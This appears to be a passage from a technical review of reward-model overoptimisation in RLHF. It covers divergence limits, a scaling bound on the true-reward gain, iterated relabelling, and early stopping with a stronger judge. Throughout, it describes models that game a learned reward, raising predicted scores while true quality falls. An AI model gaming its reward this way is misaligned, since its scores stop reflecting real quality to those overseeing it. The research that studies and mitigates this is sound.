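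A limit on divergence restricts good changes as well as bad ones. In the dose example, a limit of 1 prevents the disaster at 10 but also rules out the best dose. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that keeping the whole distribution of responses close to the original is too conservative.

Nearby outputs are not always safe either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) studies a small model in which the average true reward starts at 0.31. If the predictor overrates rare, poor outputs, choosing the highest-scoring output from a growing set raises the true reward to 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10. If the predictor instead overrates an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start.

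Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how the limit should depend on the amount of data. In their model, responses have normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A divergence beyond the logarithm cannot raise this ceiling and risks overoptimisation. Extra labels raise it slowly: with $p = 1$ and no limit from $K$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the ceiling from $3.9\sigma$ to $5.4\sigma$.

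In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain closely followed the square root of $\log M$. A curve based on $\log M$ itself fitted almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. The true scores again came from a large reward model.

### Collecting new labels

New labels can correct a predictor in the region that the optimiser has reached. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds. In each round they collected comparisons of the latest model's responses to 1,000 prompts, retrained the reward model and optimised against it, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. Under strong optimisation, the true score fell below zero after one round but stayed positive after four, by which point the gap between predicted and true scores was much smaller.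 The gains faded after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained.

The best results came from training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarting from the original language model each time. With this approach, each round of reward-model training needs more compute than the last, and the previous round's optimisation is lost. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest language model, that model often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation.

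A smaller number of accurate labels can show when to stop training. In the science test of *Rubric Dropout*, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% with ordinary training, while the remedy averaged at most 57.4% late in training. Stopping ordinary training near its peak would therefore have helped more than the remedy did. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much per word, so the researchers could afford it for occasional checks but not for every training step.

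It is less clear which cases to label. Choosing uncertain cases helped Madras and colleagues on small image datasets. For reward models, however, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random.
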